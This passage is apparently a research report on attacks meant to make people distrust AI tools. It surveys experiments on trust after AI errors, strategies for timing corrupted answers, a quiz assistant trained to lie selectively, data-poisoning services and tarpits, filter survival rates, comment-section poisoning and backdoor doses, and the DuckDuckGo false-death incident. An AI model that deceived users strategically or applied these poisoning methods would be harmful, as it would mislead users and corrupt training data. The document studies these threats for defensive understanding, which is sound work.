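People's reactions to errors also depend on what they consider normal. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies with 1,199 people. In one, participants read about a college whose admissions officer or algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would never graduate. Half read that colleges normally use people for this job, and half that colleges normally use algorithms. The table shows how serious and worrying they found the error, on a scale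 from 1 to 6.

| What colleges normally use | Algorithm made the error | Person made the error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
| Algorithms | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

The gap shrank by more than half when algorithms were the norm, mainly because participants judged the person more harshly. They judged the algorithm almost as harshly as before. If this holds for real tools, wider use of AI would make people less inclined to go back to a human after an error, without making them much more tolerant of the error. However, the participants only read about a mistake and didn't suffer from it.

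An attacker also can't rely on people disliking computers in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers and found a mild average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They describe this aversion as strongly dependent on context and changing quickly, so results from 2015 may not apply to people who now use chatbots every day. An analysis of more than 160 studies, which MIT Sloan summarises, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. An attacker might therefore do the most harm by making people doubt what a tool can do, but neither analysis was about reactions to errors.

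What happens after an error also affects trust and reliance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. Sun and Cryder (2020) reported in *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic* a scenario study with 302 participants, who kept trusting an algorithm that had corrected its error but lost confidence in a person who had done the same.

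### Attacking the answers people are sure about

*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiment to an attack on trust. The experiment tested whether it matters which answers an attacker corrupts. Earlier research had found that people judge an AI by how often it agrees with them on tasks where they feel confident, so a wrong answer to an easy question should reduce their trust more than a wrong answer to a hard one.

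Participants sorted pictures of birds into nine types, such as gulls and sparrows, with help from an image classifier that was 96% accurate. For each picture, they made a guess, saw the classifier's answer, and gave a final answer. The attacker added noise to some pictures so that the classifier got them wrong.

To find out which pictures people feel sure about, the researchers first had 179 other people sort birds without help. They treated a picture as easy if most of these people gave the same answer, and trained a second model to predict this for new pictures. Agreement is only a stand-in for confidence, since people can give the same answer while doubting it.

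The main experiment had 225 participants, after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks. Each participant sorted 16 pictures, five of which the attacker had corrupted. For some participants these five were random, and for others they were the pictures people were most likely to feel sure about. The researchers also varied whether the classifier gave a random wrong type or the type it measured as least like the bird in the picture. Everyone then sorted 10 untouched pictures of medium difficulty, all of which the classifier got right.

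| Outcome | Effect of corrupting easy pictures instead of random ones |
|---|---|
| Share of the last 10 final answers that matched the classifier's | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| Share that matched after the person's first guess had differed | No significant difference |
| Trust that participants reported at the end | Lower, but only marginally (p = 0.07) |

Errors on easy pictures reduced later reliance more than errors on random ones. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.031). Participants who saw errors on easy pictures also tended to rate the classifier as less competent and reliable. The kind of error made no clear difference, but this part of the test may have been weak. Lu, Li and colleagues suspect that types the classifier measures as very different can look similar to a person.

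The classifier was right about all of the last 10 pictures, so the people who relied on it less also identified fewer birds correctly. Their distrust lowered their accuracy even though the attack had ended.

The effect was small. The choice of pictures explained about 2% of the variation in reliance between people, which is a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations for two groups of equal size. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen errors on easy pictures would have relied less on the classifier about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The researchers tested three outcomes, and none had a p-value below about 0.017, the threshold under a strict correction for multiple tests. The second row of the table is probably the purest measure of the classifier's influence, because it leaves out cases where the person already agreed with the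 classifier, and it showed no significant effect.

The experiment compared two ways of placing five errors and had no control group without attacks, so it can't measure how much trust the errors destroyed in total. The system also got five of 16 answers wrong, a rate so high that an owner would notice.

The attacker in this study knew everything about the classifier and altered the pictures it was shown, rather than poisoning its data. Users see only the wrong answer, so they might well react the same way to poisoning. But a poisoner has to choose subjects in advance and can't pick the moment for each error. The nearest equivalent to choosing the moment would be to corrupt subjects that most users know well. The study also used an image classifier that gave one-word answers, while a chatbot can produce arguments for its wrong answers.

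### A model of hidden trust

Lu, Li and colleagues also designed a strategy for an attacker who can watch a user and decide, task by task, whether to corrupt the next answer. It treats the user as having one of several levels of trust, which the attacker can't observe. Two sets of probabilities describe the user's behaviour:

- **Changes in trust.** The chance of moving from one level to another depends on the current level, on whether the user is likely to feel sure about the task, and on whether the attacker corrupts the answer.
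- **Acceptance.** The chance that the user accepts the answer depends on the new level of trust and the same two conditions.

The attacker estimates both sets from records of what earlier users accepted and rejected. Each choice a new user makes then updates the attacker's estimate of that user's trust. Before every task, the attacker compares attacking with waiting, looking two tasks ahead, and tries to maximise:

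score = 0.5 × answers rejected − c × attacks

Here, c is the downside of an attack for the attacker, such as the risk of exposure. When c was low, the strategy did about as well as attacking every time, and when c was high, about as well as never attacking. At intermediate values, it outperformed both, as well as random attacks and a simple rule of attacking whenever the user was likely to feel sure.

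All the users in these tests were simulated. In one test, their behaviour came from a model of the same kind as the attacker's, fitted to the bird experiment, so the attacker's assumptions about them were bound to be roughly right. In another, the researchers invented a sceptical type of user and a trusting one. When the trusting type is sure of a task, it accepts 90% of untouched answers and 20% of corrupted ones. When unsure, it accepts 80% and 60%. Corrupting an answer therefore gains the attacker 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 points when the user is sure, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 when the user is unsure. If each attack carries a penalty of 0.2 points, it is worthwhile only when the user is sure.

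But these invented users never lose trust, because their acceptance rates stay the same however many errors they see. The score also counts every rejection, even when a user sensibly ignores one wrong answer and keeps using the tool. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean lasting distrust, and the experiment doesn't show that the strategy would drive real people away.

### Wrong answers with convincing explanations

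Chatbots usually explain their answers, and a good explanation can hide an error. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed each of 205 people 40 exam questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the explanations for right and wrong answers in the same range of styles, for example with citations or step-by-step reasoning. Participants rated how much they trusted each answer from 1 to 7 and said what their rating was based on.

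| Ratings | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Based on the participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |

The study's main finding is that about 65% of the ratings were based on the explanation, and that these ratings hardly depended on whether the answer was right. Across all ratings, people still trusted wrong answers less, by 0.37 points. The gap was 1.29 points on easy questions, but on hard ones people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

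This agrees with the bird experiment, although one study measured trust in each answer and the other measured later behaviour. Errors lower trust where people can check the answer themselves. But in medicine, where a false answer could do the most harm, participants trusted the wrong answers more. Planting medical misinformation, as Alber and colleagues did, therefore looks like a poor way to discredit a chatbot.

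Wrong answers reduced trust most among the people better placed to spot them. Trust fell by 0.56 points among participants with a bachelor's degree and 0.59 among those with a master's, but by only 0.19 among those with less education. It fell by 0.14 among people aged 18 to 24 and by 1.07 among the few aged 65 or over. An attack on reliability might therefore drive away experienced users first, while those who most need protection from errors keep using the system.

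Trust fell slowly with repeated errors, by about 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 points over the session. Tiredness could also explain this, because no group saw only right answers. Fan and colleagues report a much steeper fall after a run of detected errors, from 4.1 after one to nearly 2.0 after ten in a row. But they counted an error as detected whenever the participant rated it 3 or lower. Someone who distrusts almost everything will give long runs of low ratings and then another low one, so the pattern may mostly reflect differences between people.

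The participants weren't professionals working in their own field, and they rated answers without having to act on them. They might have been quicker to distrust an AI whose advice had cost them money.

### A lying assistant on a quiz team

In many jobs, people soon find out whether the AI was right. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with 25 teams of three students. Each team answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing a question, the players divided points among themselves and the AI. The team earned the points it had given to whoever was right, and then saw the correct answer. The AI was right 75% of the time for the first ten questions. After that, it chose when to lie to lower the team's score without losing too much influence.

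One version of the attacker planned its lies with a simple formula for trust, in which s is the number of right answers so far, f the number of wrong ones, and a and b set how much each counts:

expected trust = (1 + a × s) ÷ (2 + a × s + b × f)

If a and b are both 1, an assistant with 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones has an expected trust of 75%, and two more errors reduce it to 64%. After 80 right and 20 wrong, two more errors would reduce it only from 79% to 78%. The formula implies that new errors reduce trust less when a tool has a long record. But it predicted how players would divide their points less accurately than assuming equal shares for everyone. A neural network that summarised only the last five rounds predicted the divisions best, which suggests that recent errors may matter more than an old reputation.

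The neural-network attacker clearly lowered the teams' scores. The formula-based attacker also seemed to lower them, but chance could explain the difference. Under the neural network's attack, players gave fewer and fewer points to the answers the AI backed, so they learned to distrust it. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the distrust came too late, after significant harm.

Unlike the errors on easy birds, the assistant's lies were not mistakes that everyone would recognise. When it lied, it supported a wrong answer from the player who had done best so far, and its planning assumed that it would tell the truth whenever all three players were right. Musaffar and colleagues warn that too many reckless errors can cause an abrupt loss of trust and limit what an attacker can do, but a saboteur who wanted people to stop trusting the assistant would make those errors deliberately.

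Trivia has quick, clear answers, unlike much real work. The study also had no attack-free comparison group, so the researchers measured the damage against each team's own first ten rounds.

### Why losing trust limits a deceiver

Each wrong answer may mislead the user, but it is also evidence that the AI is unreliable. Once users stop relying on the AI, the attacker can no longer influence their decisions. Fan and colleagues call this a "self-limiting trust–performance feedback loop" in their position paper. In the paper's simulations, a few well-timed attacks could be more effective than many. For example, an attacker does better by waiting until a run of good answers has made the user less careful.

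A simple calculation shows how the loop affects attackers with different aims. Suppose users believe every wrong answer they don't notice, and each one they notice has a 50% chance of making them quit.

| Share of wrong answers that users notice | Average number of wrong answers before a user quits | How many of those the user believes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.2 |

A deceiver wants errors like those in the top row, because users believe eight of them before they leave. A saboteur wants users to leave, so errors like those in the bottom row work better, because users leave after about two and have believed almost none. However, the 50% figure is invented, and real users may not be free to stop using the tool. Fan and colleagues also cite research showing that people under time pressure tend to follow an AI without checking.

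### From one product to AI in general

A saboteur might hope that people who lose trust in one chatbot will stop using others too. The nearest evidence comes from the 2026 explanation study, in which Fan and colleagues asked participants before and after the 40 questions how much they trusted AI in general. Most gave the same answer both times. About 10% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and about 11% moved the other way. Seeing 30 wrong answers in under an hour therefore did little to change people's view of AI as a whole. But the explanations kept participants from noticing many of the errors, so they couldn't generalise from them. The result might be different for a chatbot that kept failing at things its users knew well.

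The other experiments measured trust in a single model or assistant, or opinions about a described case, so they can't show whether distrust of one AI system spreads to others. None of them followed people using a commercial chatbot for weeks while its errors accumulated. To test whether distrust spreads, researchers could give people two unrelated chatbots, make one fail at easy questions, and record how often people still used the other. If people moved to the second chatbot, the attack would have driven customers away from one company without reducing the use of AI.

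## What campaigns and incidents show

Since at least 2024, activists have been trying to spoil the data that AI companies collect. Such a campaign can make a language model worse only if a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) picks up the bad material, the developer's filters let it through, and there is enough of it to change what the model learns. Researchers have measured the first two steps for a few campaigns. Nobody has published a measurement of the third for a model in public use, so it is not known whether these campaigns do any damage.

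### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty text and code for AI crawlers to collect. It became widely known in January 2026 through an article in The Register, a technology news site. Futurism's summary of that article quotes the project's website, which agrees with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humans and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told The Register that the technology could not be stopped because it had already spread worldwide, so only weapons such as Poison Fountain were left.

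People who discuss these campaigns often treat damaging models and making people distrust them as one aim. For example, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says the wider movement hopes models will become "too frustrating to trust".

A website owner taking part sets the site's server to forward requests from AI crawlers to Poison Fountain, which writes a new page for each request. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* describes a simpler version, in which owners put links to the corrupted data on their own pages. Because everything comes from one feed, the developer can change what all the participating sites serve at once. The developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026.

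The project's members are anonymous. The Register's source said they work for major US AI companies, but no other evidence for this has come out. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service run by its developer, who opened a Reddit forum for it in February 2026 and wrote 53.6% of the forum's posts and 22.9% of its comments. The researchers conclude that this kind of poisoning depends on a few people who maintain a shared service, while most participants promote it, discuss it or doubt it.

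Poison Fountain's operators want models to get worse in general, rather than to promote any particular answer, so their aim is better described as availability poisoning than as an attack on integrity. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues class poisoning services as integrity attacks, because the services target a model's behaviour.

### Crawler tarpits

A crawler tarpit is a maze of automatically generated pages, each of which links to more of them. A crawler that follows the links wastes time and bandwidth on worthless text. The best-known tarpit, Nepenthes, appeared in January 2025. It generates text by copying which words tend to follow which in a sample of real writing, so its sentences look normal for a few words at a time but make no sense as a whole. It also sends its pages slowly to keep the crawler waiting. Iocaine, released the same month, produces titles, strings of words and links, but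 no articles. Miasma, a newer tool, takes its text from Poison Fountain and adds links back to itself.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested how well this works by sending a crawler into their own copy of Iocaine and into an ordinary site with similar pages. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine it found more than four new addresses for every page it fetched, and when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 requests, 5,053 addresses were still waiting. A crawler with a sensible limit on requests per site would waste far fewer of them.

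Tarpits mainly attack data collection. They cost AI companies money and give website owners some revenge on crawlers that ignore requests to stay away. Any nonsense from a tarpit that ends up in a training set is a side effect, which a developer can avoid by throwing the pages out.

### How many activists use data poisoning?

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied what opponents of AI do by collecting 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, written between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026. Of these communities, 21 exist to oppose, support or argue about AI, and four discuss it generally. A keyword search picked out 23,913 posts, and a language model classified 3,312 of them as describing an action against AI. On a sample, the model's classifications agreed closely with those of human readers.

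Only 151 of the 3,312 posts, or 4.6%, were about data poisoning, and 59 of those came from Poison Fountain's own forum. Another 64 were about tarpits. In the communities devoted to the conflict, people talked far more about image cloaking, altering a picture so that models can't learn from it properly. In the general communities, they mostly discussed tools for detecting AI-written text, often in connection with schoolwork.

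The 4.6% is a share of "actions", which here means posts that propose, share or seriously discuss an action, so 151 posts don't mean 151 acts of poisoning. The researchers also classified most posts about Nightshade, a tool that poisons image generators, as image cloaking. Nightshade came up in 465 posts, three times as many as the whole data-poisoning category. On the other hand, the keyword search missed most actions that don't involve a named tool. When the researchers checked 2,000 posts the search hadn't selected, they found 31 more actions. At that rate the search missed around 14,000, and unless many of those were data poisoning, the true share is nearer 1%.

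People claimed to have used a tool in only 57 of 465 discussion threads about nine tools. They disagreed about whether the tools work. Among threads with testable claims, there were 11 in which people asserted that the output gets past training-data filters and 16 in which they expected the filters to remove it.

### What Poison Fountain produces

In August 2026 the researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 322 by hand for false statements, broken logic, and calls to software functions that don't exist or are misused. They found at least one such defect in 66.5% of the code responses and 69.6% of the text responses. One piece of code had valid syntax but two swapped branches, so it saved a blank whenever there was a value to save. A sports report read fluently but named a baseball team that doesn't exist, the Fort Worth Astros.

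The three checkers agreed almost perfectly, but they audited only Poison Fountain's output. Ordinary code has bugs too, so the audit can't show how much worse this code is than what developers already train on. On one automatic check, Poison Fountain's code did better than a standard collection of real code. 3% of its files referred to outside components that the tool couldn't find, compared with 10% of the real files.

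### Getting through the filters

Developers make a training set by passing raw web pages and code through a curation pipeline, a series of filters that removes spam, duplicates, foreign-language pages and text that looks badly written. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt four public pipelines and ran the poison through them.

StarCoder2, a pipeline that filters code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters did not improve Poison Fountain's code, and 65.2% of what they kept had defects. Most of the files passed because they look like proper code, which is what StarCoder2 checks for.

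But StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, whereas Poison Fountain serves its code on web pages. The 93.6% is the share that would survive if somebody first uploaded the code to such a repository. At least one tool exists for this, but the researchers didn't measure how much poisoned code has reached public repositories.

For text, the result depended on the pipeline.

| Material | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
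|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

DCLM kept only 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text, but it also kept only 0.2% of genuine documentation. Most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, and the pipelines that rejected it did so mostly because of that format, never because the content was wrong. A classifier that rates pages for educational value gave Poison Fountain's text a slightly higher average score than ordinary text from FineWeb. Unfiltered web pages do badly in the table partly because only 28% of them were in English, which these pipelines require.

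Most tarpit text failed to pass the filters, but text from a home-made tarpit on one blogger's website passed FineWeb's 69% of the time and C4's 64%. This text was similar nonsense, so the difference came from how the pages were laid out. Both sides of the Reddit argument were therefore partly right.

These are public pipelines. The leading AI companies use their own, which may be much stricter, and they don't publish the details.

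### How much has reached a training set?

A poisoned page that can survive a filter matters only if a crawler has collected it. AI companies don't disclose what their crawlers fetch, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in open training sets, for eight sites that Reddit users had identified as serving poison or tarpit pages. They checked the content of every page archived from those sites. The table covers January to June 2026.

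| Site | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's feed | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| The blogger's tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Five other sites | 0 | 0 |

Fourteen captures in half a year is very few for a service that offers an endless supply. Ten were code and four were text. Even at C4's rate, the highest of the three, only about two of the four text documents would end up in a training set.

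Common Crawl may hold more of this material than the researchers could find. If a website passes crawlers on to Poison Fountain, the archive may store the result under that website's address, and because the service writes something new each time, nobody can search for a known passage. The researchers checked one independent site that had announced it was using Poison Fountain and found no record of it in Common Crawl. All three sites in the table with any captures belong to the people who built the tools, so the table is weak evidence that volunteers have spread the material widely.

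Finally, the researchers looked inside a finished training set, the FineWeb dataset, which its developers made with the pipeline of the same name. Its web pages run up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, but Nepenthes was already running, and Common Crawl had captured 53 of its pages that year. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb that came from two of the four crawls involved, more than 443 million documents, and found one Nepenthes page. It contained phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. Based on the pipeline tests, about one page would be expected, because the crawl it came from held 34 Nepenthes captures and FineWeb's filters keep about 3% of such pages.

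Poison from a real campaign can end up in a published training set. The researchers didn't train a model on this material, and a single page of nonsense among 443 million documents is very unlikely to make a noticeable difference.

### Planting text in other people's comment sections

A saboteur who doesn't own a popular website can post comments on other people's. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would reach a training set. The researchers replaced existing comments on archived Common Crawl pages with their own, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, an open training set.

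Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The program that extracts the text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that got this far passed the filters. Multiplying these gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would be more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To get that many into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which have no comment section.

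The estimate is probably too high. It assumes that the attacker can post on every page with comments, but in the researchers' count of comment platforms, only 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the figure would fall to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would lower it further. The comparison with Wikipedia also counts documents rather than words. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so their share of the text would be much smaller than their share of the documents.

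Developers increasingly have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it, which protects against nonsense much better than against plausible falsehoods. When Graf and colleagues rewrote poisoned pages this way, the gibberish from a denial-of-service backdoor survived in only 1.2% of them, while a claim that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%. They also tried writing comments designed to confuse a model about its own identity, such as a claim to be ChatGPT, which an attacker might use to undermine trust in the model or its developer. Having a language model revise these and other false claims over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, didn't significantly improve their survival.

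Adverts were useless for this purpose. The researchers found no advertiser's text in over a million advertising slots on archived pages, because adverts load separately from the page that the crawler stores.

Graf and colleagues did train models, but with set doses of poison rather than the amount the comment route would have delivered. The poison praised one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the promoted company in 52.5% of comparisons when trained on clean data and in 63.7% when 0.001% of the training text was poisoned. Fine-tuning on clean data shrank this gap from 11.2 points to 2.3. A hundred times as much poison produced a gap of 19 points before fine-tuning and 2.6 after it. The researchers tested only steering and didn't check whether the models got worse at anything else. Their results suggest that fine-tuning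 can remove most of the effect of small amounts of planted opinion before a chatbot reaches its users, at least for models of this size.

### The DuckDuckGo incident

The clearest case of activists getting a falsehood into a product that people were using dates from June 2026 and involved r/poisonai, a Reddit forum separate from Poison Fountain's. Its members post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The forum started in January and had 45,000 subscribers by the time of the incident, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) gives a figure of 46,000 in August.

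A running joke on the forum was that the US vice-president, JD Vance, had died of rabies. The website WKNA49 then published a story, written as news, that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after Vance bit him. Later that month, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an answer stating that both men were dead. The answer came from Search Assist, a feature that writes a short answer above the search results. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and corrected the answer.

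News coverage described this as data poisoning without always distinguishing a poisoned model from a poisoned search result. The evidence points strongly to retrieval:

- **The citations.** The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report.
- **The design.** DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that Search Assist looks for relevant web pages and writes its answer from what they contain.
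- **The dates.** Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, lists the outside models that the company's AI tools use. They include Claude 4.5 Haiku and gpt-oss-120b, which came out in 2025 and can't have learned in training about a death dated June 2026.
- **The correction.** DuckDuckGo uses other companies' models and can't retrain most of them, but it can change which pages Search Assist reads or block an answer.

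There is little evidence that the answer came from training data. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, attributes the answer to poisoned training data but offers no evidence that would outweigh the citations. The forum's older posts about Vance could in principle have been in some model's training data and might have made that model more likely to repeat the story, but nobody has shown that they were in the data.

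Reddit's part was also less direct than some coverage suggests. Tom's Guide reports that the AI took its information from Reddit, which conflicts with the citations in the incident database. It is more likely that a joke on Reddit led to an article on WKNA49, which the search engine then picked up. The model then didn't detect that its other source didn't support the story. A user who saw ABC News among the sources might even have found the answer more credible.

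This can take one person rather than 45,000. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. That is far too fast for the page to have entered their training data, so they must have found it by searching, despite Schneier's title. The web had almost nothing else on the subject of either falsehood, a death that hadn't happened and a contest that didn't exist, so few sound documents contradicted them.

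The rabies story was a good choice for discrediting an AI product because anyone could see that it was false, and obvious errors lowered reliance the most in the experiments on people. The incident also got a lot of press. Dellinger thought it could undermine trust in DuckDuckGo's search results, which is plausible, but no one has published figures on how many users saw the answer or whether any stopped using Search Assist. The service stayed up, and the known damage was one wrong answer, which the company fixed.

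### An insider at ByteDance

Unlike activists on the open web, an employee may not have to get past crawlers and filters. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Posts on Chinese social media had claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those claims seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products and large language models weren't affected. The following month, Chinese media reported that the company was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

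This is the only case here in which the victim confirmed that somebody had disrupted training. It may not have been data poisoning, because accounts circulating online described malicious code and ByteDance's statement didn't explain the method. It also harmed the developers, who lost work and computing time, rather than users. The case shows how much a person's position matters, since one intern apparently did more confirmed damage to a training run than any public campaign has.

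If true, The Register's claim about Poison Fountain's membership would matter more than the service itself, because people who work at AI companies might be able to corrupt training data or code directly. There is no evidence that any member has tried to do this.

### Has any deployed model got worse?

No published measurement shows that Poison Fountain, a tarpit or r/poisonai has made a deployed model less accurate. The closest test of deployed systems used propaganda from foreign governments, some of which researchers suspect of trying to influence AI answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the experiment, done with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Popular chatbots mostly pushed back against the false stories. The AI summaries above search results did worse but still rejected most of them. The experiment tested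 selected falsehoods rather than general ability and had no earlier results for comparison, so it can't rule out a decline in accuracy. Like the DuckDuckGo case, it suggests that AI search summaries are more vulnerable than chatbots.

Nobody has measured a loss, but one may have occurred. AI companies rarely disclose what they train on, and each new model differs from the last in so many ways that an outsider couldn't isolate the effect of some bad pages. To measure that effect, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the suspect material, which is expensive.

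Still, a large effect so far is unlikely, given what researchers know about the scale of the poisoning. Xiao and colleagues found that a model clearly got worse at programming when 10% of its fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 443 million FineWeb documents for known tarpit pages and found one, whereas 10% would be about 44 million. The comparison is rough, because pretraining differs from fine-tuning and the search covered only known pages, but the gap is enormous. Poison Fountain's errors also differ from page to page, so they don't reinforce a single wrong answer that could outweigh the correct examples. The risk would be greater for rarely documented software and for a small company that trains on a narrow dataset with few checks.

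## Who gains when people stop trusting AI tools

Suppose one of these campaigns worked, and people began to avoid an AI tool because of it. The tool's users would lose something, but their loss wouldn't necessarily benefit the attacker. The reasoning behind an attack on trust consists of four claims:

1. The tool helps the people who use it.
2. Visible errors make them use it less.
3. Using it less costs them more than the errors do.
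4. The attacker gains from that cost.

The experiments with people somewhat support the claim about visible errors, though most of the effects were modest. The other claims depend on how good the tool is, how much less its users rely on it, and who the attacker is.

### What lost reliance costs

Suppose an AI tool is right in 95% of cases, its users are right in 80% when they decide alone, and they follow the tool in 90% of cases. If they are equally likely to follow it when it is right and when it is wrong, then:

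right decisions = reliance × AI's accuracy + (1 − reliance) × people's accuracy

This gives 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%. The table shows what happens when the AI's accuracy or the users' reliance changes.

| Situation | AI's accuracy | Reliance | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 95% | 90% | 93.5% |
| AI slightly worse, users carry on | 94% | 90% | 92.6% |
| AI unchanged, users pull back | 95% | 60% | 89.0% |
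| AI slightly worse, users pull back | 94% | 60% | 88.4% |
| AI much worse, users carry on | 70% | 90% | 71.0% |
| AI much worse, users pull back | 70% | 60% | 74.0% |

Users lose 0.9 points from one extra error per hundred answers and 4.5 points from the fall in reliance. To do as much harm through errors alone, an attacker would have to lower the AI's accuracy to 90%.

But one extra error per hundred probably wouldn't lower reliance by 30 points. Among people who thought Dietvorst and colleagues' model was better than they were, seeing its forecasts lowered the share who bet on it by only 8 points. If reliance here fell by 8 points from 90%, the lost reliance would lower users' accuracy by 1.2 points, only slightly more than the extra errors would. If reliance fell by less than 6 points, the errors would lower accuracy more than the distrust would.

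The formula also assumes that users choose at random which of the AI's answers to stop following. Suppose instead that they still follow the AI in 60% of cases, and the 40% they now decide for themselves include everything it gets wrong. They would then make the right decision in 92% of cases. This is a problem for the attacker because obvious errors on a familiar topic seem to be the best way to make people distrust the AI, but they also show people which answers to ignore.

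Distrust protects users when the AI is less accurate than they are, which here means below 80%. If it is right only 70% of the time, users who rely on it less do better than those who keep relying on it as before, and users who stop using it do best, with 80% accuracy. An attacker who has damaged a tool that badly would do more harm if people kept trusting it, so distrust helps the attacker mainly when the tool is still good but seems unreliable.

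Users who stop trusting an AI tool can lose time as well as accuracy, because a tool that is right no more often than they are may still save them hours of work.

### Turning the loss into a gain

Spammers profit most directly, because their spam arrives as soon as a user switches off a ruined filter. However, the attack also benefits spammers who didn't pay for it, so whoever did gets only part of the return.

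A company that discredits a competitor gains only those customers who then choose its product. Suppose three chatbot companies have 60%, 30% and 10% of the market, and the smallest drives away a sixth of the largest one's users. If those users divide between the other two in proportion to their size, the attacker gains 2.5% of the market, while the middle company gains 7.5% without doing anything. If people start to distrust chatbots in general, the attacker may also lose some of its own users. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists corporate competitors among those who could plausibly poison data, but none of the report's four main cases involves one.

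Activists want AI companies to earn less, pay for the work they train on, or stop building larger models. They don't need users to lose anything, though they may see harm to users as a means or as a regrettable side effect. They can also gain without affecting any model, since a campaign that people believe in attracts supporters and publicity. On Poison Fountain's forum, Zhang and colleagues found claims that the service works in 39.5% of the 306 threads and scepticism in 16.3%.

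A state in conflict with another usually benefits from the other side's losses, even if it gains nothing else. States are therefore the attackers with the clearest interest in making people distrust AI tools, and most writing on deliberate attacks on trust in AI is about them.

### Commanders who doubt their software

Mary O'Brien, then the US Air Force's intelligence chief, told a conference that if an adversary could introduce uncertainty into any part of the process, "we're kind of dead in the water", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. According to an article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, decision-support software gives commanders an advantage only if they can use its speed. Having a person check the output is one of the main protections against manipulation, but it takes time. An attacker may therefore be able to remove the advantage just by prompting extra checks,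 even if the enemy keeps using the software.

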